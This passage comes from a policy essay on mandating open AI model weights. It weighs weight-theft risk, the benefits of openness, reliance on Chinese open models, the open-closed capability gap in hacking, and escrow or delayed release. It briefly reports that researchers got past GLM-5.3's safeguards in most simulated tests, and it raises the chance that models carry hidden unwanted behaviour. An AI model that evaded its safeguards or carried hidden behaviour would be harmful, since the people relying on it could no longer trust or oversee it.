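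The most discussed recent case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring work only if the company running the model keeps them on. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attempts failed against safeguarded Claude models.

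Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Z.ai's. But AISI, a government body, also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, barely hindered its tests.

A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reported that a model's resulting ignorance of certain biological threats was much harder to undo than ordinary refusals. Doing the same for cybersecurity would be difficult, because finding a flaw in software requires much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

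### Ten holders of one secret

A mandate could require the developer to license the weights to a few approved companies instead of publishing them. The developer could then verify the companies' identities, inspect their security and forbid them to pass the weights on. Attackers would get the model only if one of the copies leaked.

Suppose each holder of the weights independently has a 2% chance each year of having its copy stolen. With ten holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Every holder has the whole model, so a single theft leaks all of it, whereas an outage at one of several cloud companies affects only those who depend on that company. Choosing ten very different companies doesn't reduce the loss from a theft, and a determined attacker will look for the weakest of them.

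| Holders, including the developer | Yearly chance of theft per holder | Chance of a total leak within a year | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 1% |

To keep the overall risk the same as with one holder, each of the ten would have to be about ten times as secure as the developer had been. More than one company may already hold the weights, however. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which presumably puts copies in their data centres. Going from three holders to ten would add about 12 percentage points to the yearly risk, instead of 16.

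The six-month column matters because secret weights lose value once equally good models are public. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable rate of theft. Two early cases suggest that limited sharing can fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to many approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a single early customer had leaked it.

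In the first weeks, a secret theft of model weights could also do more harm than publication. After publication, defenders have the model too and know they need to prepare, whereas a thief may use it while defenders still think it is secure.

### Protecting weights from capable attackers

The best-known guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, including bribing staff and compromising suppliers. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states even when the theft is a priority for them. They thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

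The recommendations in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* include keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Licensing the weights to several competitors puts copies on more systems and gives more people access, even if each competitor is careful.

Model weights are large files, so developers can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to do this on the systems that hold its weights, which gives staff more time to notice a theft. The limit is part of a set of protections that Anthropic did not design to stop states that specifically target the company. A licensee could install the same limit, but the developer would first have to send it a full copy of the weights by some other route, and attackers could target that transfer.

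A mandate could require licensees to match the developer's security. This would protect the weights better than a simple duty to share, but few companies could afford it. The remaining licensees might be the large cloud companies that already dominate the market.

### The case for openness

Holding a copy of a model's weights protects a business from losing access to the model. When export controls took Anthropic's models out of public access in June, a company with downloaded weights could have kept its own model running. Commercial disputes can also cut off access. Ramzanali and Rajan describe how Anthropic, which had already restricted Windsurf's access, also blocked xAI, a competing AI developer, from using its models through the programming tool Cursor. An application that runs on a downloaded model also keeps working when the developer's servers go down.

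Open models have practical advantages even when no supplier fails. AISI notes that users can run them privately, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt them to particular tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal, where a hosted model would not work. However, many such uses need only a small model, so they do not require anyone to publish a frontier one.

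Access to weights also helps outside researchers scrutinize a model. They can examine how it works inside and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while an API lets them study only what the model does. When weights are not open, the developer might choose which researchers get access and what they may publish. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research.

Openness can also reduce concentration. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of business spending on model APIs, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, said that the ability to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry" for start-ups, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). Many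 companies can host the same open model, so customers can switch hosts if one raises its price or has an outage.

Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, Meta and others made several of these arguments in an open letter that SiliconANGLE reported on. Some of them have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models. But hospitals and small firms also have reasons to want a model that nobody can switch off.

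The gain in resilience depends on which models companies install. If most choose the same open model, they no longer depend on one data centre, but they share the model's weaknesses, and no single company could correct every copy.

### Dependence on Chinese open models

Many American businesses have already adopted open models, mostly without paying the developers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their investigation into the use of Chinese open models. The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

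Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and the committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduced the risk of sending users' data to China.

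The House Homeland Security Committee compares the trend to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. A model may be harder to find than a radio mast because companies can rename it, alter it and build it into other products. It could also carry unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The committees add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

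The comparison with Huawei overstates one part of the risk, because a Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded. The developer can withhold the next version, leaving the customer with a model that still works but gradually becomes outdated. This gives it some power over customers, though less than the provider of a hosted model has. The concern about hidden behaviour is more serious because it applies to the copy already in use.

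The chairs want the United States to develop open models of its own. A mandate could supply them by forcing American developers to publish their weights, but public funding or purchasing could also produce them without forcing anyone to release a dangerous model. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model without a mandate on 1 December, eleven days after the report.

### How much risk a mandate would add

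Forcing a developer to publish its model weights adds little risk if equally capable models are about to become public anyway. The size of the gap between open and closed models therefore matters to both sides.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows every day until a better open model arrives, so any estimate depends partly on the date it is made.

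In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 6 months |
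| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

If a law required every developer to publish a model's weights on the day it began selling the model, these estimates imply that the public would get each level of general ability about three months sooner and attackers would get each level of hacking ability about six months sooner. The extra risk from any one model would fade as other open models caught up. But each new release would add new risk, so for as long as the law lasted, attackers would stay about six months ahead of where they would have been without it.

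Six months can matter a great deal. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during its limited release. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that an open release of Mythos would have been a disaster. Lambert had argued that it would have accelerated existing risks without changing their scale, since little public harm followed the release of GLM-5.3. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. A surge of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert still largely held to the argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

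The House report cites a more direct case, in which attackers breached several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October and, according to public reports, used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use such models, but not that the breaches would have failed without them.

The gap could also be a poor guide to what a mandate would do. It compares models on public sale, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Because the gap is an average, it can hide a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. A mandate would itself change the gap, because other developers could build on the released weights, and a company that had to publish the weights of any model it sold might keep its best model for internal use.

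A short gap between frontier models and downloadable ones weakens the arguments both for and against a mandate. A competitor that can download a model only three months behind will struggle to prove that the frontier model is indispensable. If the gap grew to two years, the competitor would have a much stronger claim, but publishing the frontier model's weights would also be much more dangerous.

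### Delay, secured hosting and escrow

Regulators do not have to choose between secrecy and immediate publication.

| Design | Who can run the model | What happens if the provider fails | Can the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Anyone | Users carry on | No |
| Licence to several companies | The licensees | The other holders carry on | Only while no copy has leaked |
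| Delayed publication | Anyone, after a set period | Users carry on with an older model | No, once the period ends |
| Secured facility | Approved companies, inside the facility | They carry on only if someone else runs the facility | Yes |
| Escrow | Nobody until an agreed event, then a chosen operator | Service resumes after a delay | Yes, while the weights stay secure |

If developers had to publish a model's weights seven months after its launch, comparable hacking ability would probably be public already. Competitors would get an older model, which is less useful for matching the leader but good enough for research and many products. Z.ai voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The model's safeguards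 still proved weak, so the delay's only benefit was to give defenders more time.

A fixed date for publishing model weights would be risky because open models might not have caught up by then. A better rule would require publication only after tests showed that an open model already had the same dangerous abilities, and would let a safety body postpone publication. The developer should not run those tests alone, since it would profit from any delay.

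In a secured facility, a competitor can adapt and run the model without the weights ever leaving. Some chips can also keep weights encrypted in memory, so that even the data centre's operator should not be able to read them. This protection is useful, but researchers showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access could defeat several versions of it. The operator would also have to keep the competitor's data from the developer and test each adapted model, since a competitor could weaken its safeguards by accident. An independent operator would be easier to trust with this work, but it would be one more organisation holding the weights.

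If the developer runs the access facility, it remains the only holder of the weights, but every competitor depends on the same site. Escrow addresses that dependence by having an outside custodian store an encrypted copy and release it to a chosen operator if the developer goes bankrupt or ends the service. Splitting the decryption key among several custodians would force a thief to compromise more than one of them.

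The operator would also need chips, software and staff who know how to run the model. Without regular rehearsals, restoring a service that millions of people use could take weeks. Escrow would therefore do little during an outage like Amazon's in October 2025, which ended within a day. It would be more useful if a provider collapsed and its customers had no time to move. It might not help after a government order like the one in June, because the authority that banned the model could also forbid the custodian to release it.
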